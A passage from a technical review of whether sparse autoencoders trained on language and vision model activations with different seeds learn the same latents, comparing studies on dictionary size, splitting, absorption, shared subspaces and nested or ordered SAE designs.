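When the researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply. Training SAEs on the same data in the same order is therefore not enough to make them agree. Latents from the untrained network could still have descriptions that scored highly, so a readable description does not guarantee that a latent will reappear.

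As the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more slowly. Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 80 raised the unstable share from 5% to 12% and lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%, which agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found.

The effect of dictionary size was less uniform. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three sizes on three models, and the smallest and largest gave these results:

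| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
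| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much. Another table in the same paper gives different figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents (9.8% unstable and 52.2% stable), with no explanation for the difference.

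The unstable share rose in five of the nine cases and fell in four, while the stable share fell in seven. The share between these two extremes grew in every GPT-2 and Gemma layer. In layer 18 of Gemma, for example, it rose from 31% to 47% of the dictionary. Many latents in these larger dictionaries appear in only some runs, as one would expect if each run produced one of a larger set of possible divisions.

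The number of stable latents can also rise while their share of the dictionary falls. In layer 18 of Gemma, the number went from about 11,200 to about 33,400, even though the share dropped by 17 percentage points. The number rose in all nine cases. Paulo and Belrose wrote in their preprint that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". That may be true of the dictionary as a whole, but a larger dictionary can still contain more latents that another run would reproduce.

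### Why the studies disagree about size

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of summary statistic. The unstable share measures only one end of the distribution, so it can fall even when overall agreement falls too. In layer 7 of GPT-2, both the unstable and stable shares fell. Most of the results from Gerasimov and colleagues show the same trend as those from Paulo and Belrose when measured by the stable share.

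The early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia are harder to reconcile, because there the larger dictionaries had both fewer unstable latents and more stable ones. The matching rule could contribute, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders. Suppose a general latent for a feature $p$ has lost $n$ specific cases to other latents. If we extend Chanin and colleagues' construction to $n$ cases, the decoder direction stays at $p$, but the encoder direction becomes $p - c_1 - \dots - c_n$, so that the latent stays silent on each case. Its cosine with an intact encoder is

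$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n}}$$

which is 0.71 for one case, 0.58 for two and 0.50 for three. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, so a rule that includes the encoder could show agreement falling while a decoder-only rule showed no change. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated.

The two studies differ in the level of agreement as well as the trend. With 32,768 latents, the stable shares that Gerasimov and colleagues reported for Pythia-160M imply that at least 52% of latents would have a match in a typical second run in each of the three layers. Paulo and Belrose found 42% at the same dictionary size. But the studies used different matching rules and training text, and one used the residual stream while the other used MLP outputs.

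Differences between models alone can't explain the conflicting results on dictionary size. Within Pythia-160M, under the same matching rule, the unstable share fell by almost two thirds in layer 4 as the dictionary grew, but rose more than sevenfold in layer 7. Almost all of the layer 7 increase came between 32,768 latents, where the unstable share was 9.6%, and 65,536. Gerasimov and colleagues did not explain this increase. Dead latents could be responsible, although the researchers added a loss term meant to prevent them.

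Training length matters too, because each latent in a larger dictionary gets fewer training examples from the same number of tokens. With 64 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 0.39% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 and on 0.10% in a dictionary of 65,536. Liu found that an apparent effect of size on agreement disappeared with enough training. But Paulo and Belrose used eight times as many tokens as Gerasimov and colleagues and found that agreement declined more consistently with size, so a shortage of training can't easily account for the difference between the two studies. Separating these explanations would require applying both matching rules to the same SAEs at several sizes and training lengths.

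### Less data and shared starting weights

Ghosh and colleagues showed that SAEs can reconstruct activations accurately long before their latents stabilize. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The share of matched latents rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for ReLU SAEs. But reconstructions from the SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE's did.

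Each activation was used only once, so at a fixed batch size the runs on less data should also have made fewer updates, although the paper describes the number of training steps as fixed. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly separate the effect of data variety from that of training length. In a comparison between seeds, good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionaries were trained for long enough.

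The experiment changed the amount of data rather than the seed. The runs probably started from the same weights, because in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same position number in both SAEs. By chance, fewer than one pair in 16,000 should share a position number. Starting from the same weights makes agreement easier, so runs with different seeds might agree even less.

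Some latents may also have had a recognisable partner early in training because the two began in the same place. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings for the BatchTopK SAE already agreed on a partner for 67% of latents, though nearly all these pairs were below the 0.7 threshold. One of the two pairs with matching position numbers had an average cosine similarity below 0.2, and the descriptions of its latents had little in common beyond mathematics.

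Gemma Scope has the same problem, because all of its SAEs started from the same seed, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose. Other researchers had used Gemma Scope to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed. If two SAEs of equal size start with identical weights, latent 500 initially points in the same direction in both, and training may not move it far enough to remove the resemblance. Agreement between two such SAEs could therefore come partly from their initial weights.

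The shared seed may matter less for the two Gemma Scope SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared, because one seed doesn't necessarily produce the same starting directions in SAEs of different sizes, as these were. It doesn't affect the Gemma results from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained their own SAEs with different seeds.

### Common and rare features

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about agreement between seeds. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens. For TopK SAEs, the average decoder cosine similarity between matched latents (PW-MCC) was about 0.80. They had chosen the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable agreement than to that of a typical SAE.

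An average of 0.80 also doesn't mean that 80% of latents match, since the average would be the same if 60% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had a cosine of 0.5. But Song and colleagues reported that 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so agreement was high for most of the dictionary. The smaller dictionary, the tuned settings and the lack of an encoder test are all reasons to expect a figure above 42%.

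Latents that fired more often matched much more closely between seeds. Those that fired on fewer than about 2 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired on more than about 27,000 per million. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

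To see why frequency matters, Song and colleagues built synthetic data with 800 features in ten equal clusters. Each input contained features from only one cluster, and some clusters were much more common than others. They trained SAEs with 80 latents and counted how many went to each cluster. If cluster $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and the dictionary has $m$ latents, the number it receives is roughly

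$$D_i \approx m\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34$$

Because $\beta$ is above 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share of latents. The most common cluster, which occurred on 34% of inputs, receives about 36 of the 80 latents by this formula, while a proportional division would give it 27. The rarest cluster receives fewer than two latents for its 80 features.

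Agreement between runs therefore depends on the number of latents a cluster receives divided by the number of features in it. When this ratio is well above or below 1, runs are less likely to agree, as in the earlier tests with too many or too few latents. Song and colleagues point out that a single dictionary can have a ratio above 1 for common content and far below 1 for rare content. Even if we know that two dictionaries both have 16,384 latents, we don't know how finely either one divides a particular concept.

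### Same size, different divisions

Under some conditions, two SAEs should learn the same dictionary. Song and colleagues adapted a theorem by Hillar and Sommer about data in which every input is a combination of exactly $k$ directions. If two dictionaries reconstruct a suitable set of inputs perfectly, and neither can produce the same input from two different sets of $k$ activations, then the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents.

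In a small synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, TopK SAEs of the right size came close to this; their average cosine with the true directions was 0.97. The theorem's guarantee is unattainable for real networks. The theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ inputs, a number with more than 360 digits for $m = 16{,}384$ latents with $k = 64$ active. Real SAEs also reconstruct every input with some error, which allows different dictionaries to be equally good.

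For example, suppose two unrelated concepts, such as base64 and punctuation, each have three equally common subtypes. The geometry is the same as in the earlier base64 example, so each subtype's own vector is perpendicular to the shared one and half as long. A dictionary with four latents, only one of which can be active at a time, can't have a latent for each of the six subtypes.

One run might use three latents for base64 and one for punctuation, while another does the reverse. A third might use two latents for each concept, with one covering a single subtype and the other covering the remaining two. There are nine ways to do that, because any of the three subtypes of each concept could get its own latent. All eleven dictionaries have a mean squared error of 0.083 and an L0 of 1, and no dictionary of four latents has a lower error with one active at a time. The random initial weights therefore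 determine which concept gets the finer division. Exact ties like this must be rare in real data, but seeds can still differ if training can end in any of many good solutions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss.

When the run that splits base64 is compared with the run that splits punctuation, each broad latent has a decoder cosine of 0.93 with each of the three latents that replace it in the other run. One-to-one matching gives a shared fraction of 50%, because it pairs one latent for each concept and leaves the other two in each dictionary with unrelated partners. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour gives 100%. Using activation cosine gives zero, because no pair reaches 0.7.

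Real SAEs don't behave like this example. If most disagreement came from splits that barely changed a latent's direction, nearest-neighbour matching would find many more shared latents than one-to-one matching. Paulo and Belrose found almost no difference between the two rules. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched by each rule overlapped by 98%.

Splitting could still be responsible if the new latents' directions differ enough from the broad latent's. With three subtypes, the cosine between the broad latent and each replacement drops below 0.7 once a subtype's own vector is about 1.8 times as long as the shared one. With many subtypes, the cosine drops below 0.7 once the two vectors are about equally long. Both matching rules would then count all the latents as orphans, even though the runs had only divided the same two concepts differently.

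The descriptions of unstable latents suggest where such divisions might occur. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words beginning with "Tro" or "Div", while stable ones included reflexive pronouns and the phrase "no longer". One unstable latent fired on words starting with "Rum" or "mist" and on the word "of". There are thousands of word beginnings, most of them rare, and a dictionary with too few latents for all of them can group them in many ways. Two runs could easily group them differently, and then the latents for these groups would not closely match between runs.

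## When seeds disagree, do they still describe the same part of activation space?

If two runs group rare word beginnings differently, individual latents will not match, but the two groups of latents may still point into the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this shared region by comparing subspaces. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a plane. A set of directions spans a subspace if you can reach every point in it by scaling and adding those directions.

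### Many sets of directions for one plane

Suppose a network represents a property as a point on a circle, with every angle equally common. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE could use four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. Two active latents then reconstruct any point exactly. If all four latents rotate by the same angle, the reconstruction stays exact, L0 stays at 2 and the mean L1 stays at about 1.27. Every rotation therefore has the same loss, and the initial weights determine which one a run learns.

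The four latents of one run are furthest from those of another when the two sets are rotated 45 degrees from each other. Each latent then has a decoder cosine of 0.71 and an activation cosine of 0.76 with its two nearest counterparts, so it just passes a threshold of 0.7. The cosines can be much lower in larger subspaces. In the four-dimensional example from the first section, none exceeds 0.5. With hundreds of dimensions, two randomly rotated sets of axes would almost never produce a match at 0.7.

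This differs from splitting, where grouping the narrow latents restores the match with the broad one. On the circle, every latent fires on half of the angles, so neither dictionary is coarser than the other. No group of latents from one run fires on exactly the same half as a single latent from the other, so the dictionaries agree only when all four latents of one are compared with all four of the other.

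### Comparing groups of latents

Low agreement between individual latents does not show that two seeds share a subspace. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, interprets an average cosine of about 0.35 between seeds as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions. Two dictionaries that learned unrelated features would also have a low average cosine.

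Gerasimov and colleagues tested the subspaces directly in their 96 SAEs for GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents of each SAE use. The decoder directions of a group of latents form a matrix, whose singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the group extends along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives a share $p_k$, and the effective rank is

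$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

A group that extends equally along two axes has an effective rank of 2. If one axis has 90% of the total and the other has 10%, the effective rank is 1.38.

In groups of equal size, the effective rank of the stable latents was about 0.80 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, about the same as for 768 random directions in that space. It was 0.65 for the unstable latents and 0.59 for the latents that reappeared in at most 1% of runs. The unstable latents are therefore concentrated in a smaller region than the widely spread stable ones, though that region is still large, at roughly 450 to 500 dimensions.

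The researchers then checked whether this region is the same in different runs. They took the $r$ leading axes of the unstable latents from seed $a$ and measured how much of the unstable latents from seed $s$ lies within the subspace that those axes span:

$$\text{EV}_{a\to s}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}$$

$X_s$ contains the decoder directions from seed $s$, $P_a(r)$ projects them onto the subspace from seed $a$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Because every direction has length 1, the result is the average squared length that remains after the projection. A subspace from one seed covered another seed's unstable latents nearly as well as a subspace fitted to those latents.

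In a second test that supports this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell unstable latents from the others using only their decoder directions. Its F1 score levelled off between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable", and was almost the same when they applied the classifier to a different seed. Labelling every latent unstable would score below about 0.2. The unstable latents of different runs therefore tend to point into a region at least partly distinct from the one the other latents point into.

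### A synthetic test with a known plane

To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The directions of 80 features were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 features almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true directions poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were clearly more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

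A free choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain a rate as low as a quarter. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Because activations can't be negative, at least three latents are needed to cover a plane. Three evenly spaced latents would be within 46 degrees of about three quarters of the directions in the plane, and four would be within 46 degrees of all of them. If the researchers used their usual threshold, many of the latents must also point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they include some of the ordinary features.

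A follow-up experiment suggests that the data still contained information about the directions of individual features in the plane, although ordinary SAE training did not recover them. The researchers selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. What remained should be close to one of the 20 features in the plane. They sorted these remainders into 20 clusters, and the cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were. This only works when the number of hidden features is known, so it is not a practical training method.

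Gerasimov and colleagues present this as evidence for one mechanism of instability and do not claim that it produces every unstable latent in a real model. They also note that which latents count as stable or unstable, and how many, depends on their thresholds for a match and for reappearance.

### Overlap without shared concepts

Large subspaces overlap heavily by chance. The appendix of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states that two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $k/d$, measured by mean squared cosine. For the 4-dimensional subspaces in that paper, where $d$ is 5,120, the expected overlap is below 0.1%. For 450-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, it is 59%.

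Gerasimov and colleagues compared coverage across seeds with coverage within a seed, but described a random baseline only for the synthetic data. The close agreement between the two is therefore informative only to the extent that both exceed $r/d$. Scores that compare whole layers have a similar problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several such scores are above zero even for unrelated layers, and that this baseline rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Most of the apparent convergence in global similarity disappeared after correction for this baseline.

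Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also share a subspace for reasons unrelated to the concepts they learn. Any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well must cover the directions along which they vary most. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the region used by unstable latents may come from known low-dimensional structure in transformers. The outputs of attention layers, for example, tend to occupy only part of the available space. If so, the region could be a reproducible property of the network without corresponding to any particular set of concepts.

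The untrained GPT-2, where few latents were stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds, could be a useful baseline. But Gerasimov and colleagues used it to compare single latents and did not report comparing subspaces. If unstable latents from the untrained network also shared a subspace across seeds, the overlap in the trained network would be weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

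Even perfect overlap is ambiguous, because superposition allows a network to have more features than dimensions. The two sets of perpendicular axes from the earlier four-dimensional example could be two descriptions of a single four-dimensional concept, or they could be eight unrelated features that the network stores in the same four dimensions, with each run having learned a different four. The subspaces are identical in both cases, but in the second the runs share no concept. To distinguish these cases, researchers also need to compare when the latents fire and what they contribute.

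### How much the unstable latents contribute

To measure how much unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable or unstable latents from the SAE's reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often and usually more weakly. They then measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the altered reconstruction replaced its own activations.

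Removing unstable latents hardly changed the reconstruction and only modestly impaired the predictions. Removing far fewer stable latents harmed both much more. The share of matched latents counts every latent equally, so it gives the unstable ones more weight than their contribution to the reconstruction justifies. Two dictionaries can therefore agree on most of what they reconstruct even when a substantial share of their latents don't match.

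These are averages over ordinary text, so they could hide large effects on rare inputs. A latent for words beginning with "Tro" can't affect the average much, even if it matters on the few tokens where it fires. If only one run represents a rare concept, the runs still differ in which concepts they learn.

### Crowding by near neighbours

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents were more stable across seeds where directions were packed closely together. They had expected the opposite, which would make sense if latents are unstable because a shared region allows many choices of direction. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and defined a latent's crowding as its average decoder cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. A latent counted as stable if it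 had a match at 0.7 in both other SAEs, and unstable if it had a match in neither.

When the researchers picked one stable and one unstable latent at random, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Guessing would identify the stable latent 50% of the time, and choosing the one that fired more often did so 61% of the time. Crowding was also the best single predictor in GPT-2, but its accuracy there was lower, at 70%.

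Lim and colleagues compared activations to test whether crowded latents pass the threshold only because the other SAE has many directions nearby. A stable latent and its match fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest for the most crowded latents. On the circle, by contrast, a latent midway between two counterparts would resemble both equally. So the stable latents seem to have specific counterparts rather than arbitrary neighbours in a shared subspace.

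This check covers only latents that already had a match, so it does not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' account of unstable latents. The two results are also geometrically compatible, because crowding depends on a latent's ten nearest neighbours and effective rank depends on the whole group. For example, stable latents could form tight clusters in many parts of the space, while unstable ones are more evenly spaced within a smaller region.

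Splitting adds to crowding. If many of the crowded latents come from splitting, the result means that seeds often divide the same concepts in the same way when the dictionary size is fixed, but Lim and colleagues did not test where the crowding came from. They also trained all the SAEs on the same data in the same order, which probably makes matches easier to find. Most of their experiments used only three seeds, though the effect was stronger in a check with five.

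### Removing a latent and its match

Latents that fire together could still affect the network differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, training five SAEs per setting and matching their latents one-to-one by decoder cosine. For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output vector, then did the same for the other latent. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

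| Encoder and layer | Latents | Pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 20% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 52% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 51% | 80% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 79% | 89% |

Li used the third setting to develop the test and the other three to evaluate it. When he shuffled the matches in those three, no pair passed, so the passes reflect specific correspondences between latents. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, about two in five pairs with high cosine similarity failed, so a close match in direction was not enough to pass.

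Halving the dictionary in layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the share of passing pairs from 41% to 70%. This fits the result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), where matches across seeds fell from 92% with 512 latents to 55% with 32,768. Li kept the same sparsity penalty, so L0 may have changed along with the dictionary size.

Most of these outcomes can be predicted without running the later layers. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine of a pair, $\rho$ its activation cosine, and $q$ the overall strength of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. The relative error between the two contributions is then

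$$1 + q^2 - 2\,q\,c\,\rho$$

With the same 25% limit, Li found that this formula mispredicted only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three evaluation settings. At the best possible strength, the error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so a pair can pass only if the product of its two cosines is at least 0.87. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is therefore far too low, even if the latents always fire together.

The formula also shows how granularity affects this kind of test. If a latent splits into two equal parts with the same direction, the error between the original and either part is at least 50%, and the pair fails. An absorbed child with a decoder cosine of 0.71 fails too. A parent that has lost a fifth of its cases has an error of 20% and passes. The test is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a network, because removing half of a concept has a different effect from removing all of it. But as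 a test of whether two runs learned the same concept, it has the same weakness as one-to-one matching.

To allow for splitting, Li also replaced each match with a group of up to eight latents from the second SAE, or with a weighted sum of all its latents. In any evaluation setting, at most five more pairs passed with the first method and at most 62 more with the second. If broad latents in one run often corresponded to simple sums of narrow latents in the other, many more should have passed. The test is less informative when the latent to be matched is narrow and the second SAE's latents are broader, because a sum of broader latents generally won't reproduce a narrow one.

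The test also does not rule out a shared subspace. Suppose that, in the circle example, the second run's latents are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the first run's. The best weighted sum of their contributions still approximates a single latent from the first run with an error of 43%, so it would fail the test even though both runs reconstruct the circle exactly. Only removing all four latents has the same effect in both runs, so a fair test would remove whole groups from both SAEs.

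Li also tried to use labelled objects in the images to check whether a latent keeps its meaning across seeds. In each evaluation setting, only 3 to 65 of 640 sampled latents had at least half of their activation on a single type of object, too few for a useful comparison.

### Curved concepts and their tiles

The circle is a simple example of a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied manifolds in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a curved surface. Moving the activations along these shapes changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

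Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. A small group of latents can span the subspace that contains the manifold, as the four latents do for the circle, and the same group is then used everywhere on the shape. Or different latents can cover different stretches of the manifold, like tiles. Dilution, as they call it, is between these two cases: many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

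In tests on synthetic shapes, unrelated shapes shared latents when too few latents were active, and redundant latents fired at each point when too many were active. Compact groups of latents appeared between these extremes. The Llama SAEs mostly showed dilution, since reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they fired on one year in ten, and others responded to the decade.

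Dictionary size and seed can both affect how latents tile a curve. A larger dictionary can divide the curve into more tiles, which is a form of splitting, while a different seed can shift the boundaries. Suppose seven latents each cover a seventh of a circle, and a second run shifts every boundary by half a tile. Each latent then has a decoder cosine of 0.90 with its two nearest counterparts, but an activation cosine of only about 0.50. With a threshold of 0.7, every latent would have a match by decoder cosine and none would by activation cosine. For weekdays, the gaps between the seven days favour particular boundaries. A continuous property such as temperature may have no natural boundaries, so many tilings would be equally good.

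Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability between seeds, but they used optimal transport to compare SAEs with different designs, not different seeds. The decoder directions and the activations on random text aligned only weakly, while the activations on inputs from one manifold aligned strongly. They conclude that the SAEs preserve the manifolds' shapes but not the individual latents. Some of this alignment would be expected of any accurate SAEs, because inputs chosen to vary along a single concept differ in little else that could change the activations.

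Decoder cosines may also be a poor way to find latents that belong to the same manifold. Latents that span a subspace can be perpendicular to each other, and latents that tile distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. In a test on colours, weekdays and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the correct groups from decoder cosines. Statistics on which latents fire together or exclude each other worked better. Feature families built by linking similar decoder directions, like those in the stitching experiments, could therefore miss latents that jointly represent one concept.

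## Do runs agree more when training discourages splitting?

If splitting and absorption cause much of the disagreement between seeds, a training method that reduces them should make seeds agree more. A comparison between training methods is fair only if the SAEs have the same dictionary size, L0 and reconstruction quality, because each of these can change agreement on its own. So far, researchers have mostly measured either splitting or seed agreement, not both in the same SAEs.

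### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. The latents have a fixed order, and several prefixes of the list must each reconstruct the input without help from later latents. If $M$ is the set of prefix lengths and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

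$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

The earlier absorption example shows why this helps. Suppose a prefix includes the parent's latent but not the child's. If the parent's latent fires whenever the parent feature is present, the prefix misses only the child's direction, and its mean squared error is 0.05. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the prefix misses both directions on inputs with the child feature, and the error doubles to 0.10. This works only if a prefix ends between the two latents. If both are in the same block, the loss doesn't penalize absorption.

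At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Reconstruction was slightly worse for the Matryoshka SAE, which explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

But the short prefixes are small dictionaries, so they should be prone to hedging. Matryoshka training may therefore remove some absorption but make some learned directions slightly wrong.

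These tests compare SAE designs, not seeds. They establish that nesting reduces splitting and absorption, but not that it makes runs agree.

### Ordered dictionaries

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) measured seed agreement in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. Their ordered SAEs use the most extreme form of nesting, treating every prefix length as a separate dictionary size, so no two latents are interchangeable. According to their theorem, minimising the ordered loss should recover all the true directions, from most to least common, if each input is an exact sparse combination of those directions, the directions are uniquely determined, and some are more common than others.

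The hedging example casts doubt on this theorem. Tilting the parent's latent slightly towards the child reduces the error of the one-latent prefix in proportion to the tilt, but increases the full dictionary's error only in proportion to the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total loss, so the true directions do not minimize it.

In a synthetic test with 100 features in 80 dimensions, Wang and colleagues trained ten seeds of each design and computed the average decoder cosine between matched latents:

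| Design | Between seeds | With the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The Matryoshka SAEs agreed slightly less across runs than the ordinary ones. But the synthetic features had no parent-child relationships, so there was no hierarchical absorption for nesting to prevent. In another synthetic test, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the strongest alternatives.

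On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, the ordered SAEs agreed less overall than either kind of Matryoshka SAE. Their early latents agreed more, but agreement dropped sharply later in the list and fell below that of random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70M, it fell below at about 128 latents, and fixed-prefix Matryoshka SAEs were more stable than ordered ones. These comparisons did not include ordinary TopK SAEs, so we can't tell from them whether any kind of nesting improves agreement in a language model. Wang and colleagues measured agreement and order, but not absorption.

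Wang and colleagues trained two ordered SAEs from the same initial weights on different text and found an average matched cosine of 0.8. They suspect that the later latents had not moved far from their initial weights, so some of the apparent agreement may come from the shared starting point.

### A penalty on near-duplicates

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, added a penalty for dividing one concept among latents with similar directions. For each latent $i$, the method finds the latent $j$ in the same dictionary with the closest decoder direction, and adds

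$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

where $z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations across a batch of inputs and $\rho_{ij}$ is the decoder cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. The total is averaged over latents. Perpendicular latents incur no penalty.

An L1 penalty is unchanged when a latent splits into two that keep its direction, because the activations add up to the same total. The split does change the Euclidean length of the list of activations across inputs. If a latent fires equally strongly on $N$ inputs, its list has a length proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. If two latents each take half of those inputs, their lengths add up to $2\sqrt{N/2}$ on the same scale, which is 41% more.

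On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 60 to 120 active at once, C2R reduced absorption and splitting relative to BatchTopK, without a visible loss in reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both but reconstructed less well. The mathematical argument that C2R discourages absorption requires a condition on the strengths of parent and child, which held in 88.1% of the absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues checked.

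They repeated the main experiment with five seeds, but only to check that the improvements in absorption and the other scores were reliable. They did not match latents between those runs. C2R's effect on agreement is hard to predict because it also pushes similar directions apart, and Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours tended to be more stable.

### Comparing types of SAE

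The most direct evidence on how the training objective affects agreement comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. One type, HierarchicalTopK, has a nested objective like a Matryoshka SAE, but it nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary. It trains the few strongest latents on an input to reconstruct that input as well as they can, and does the same for each larger group of the strongest latents.

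| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
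| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |

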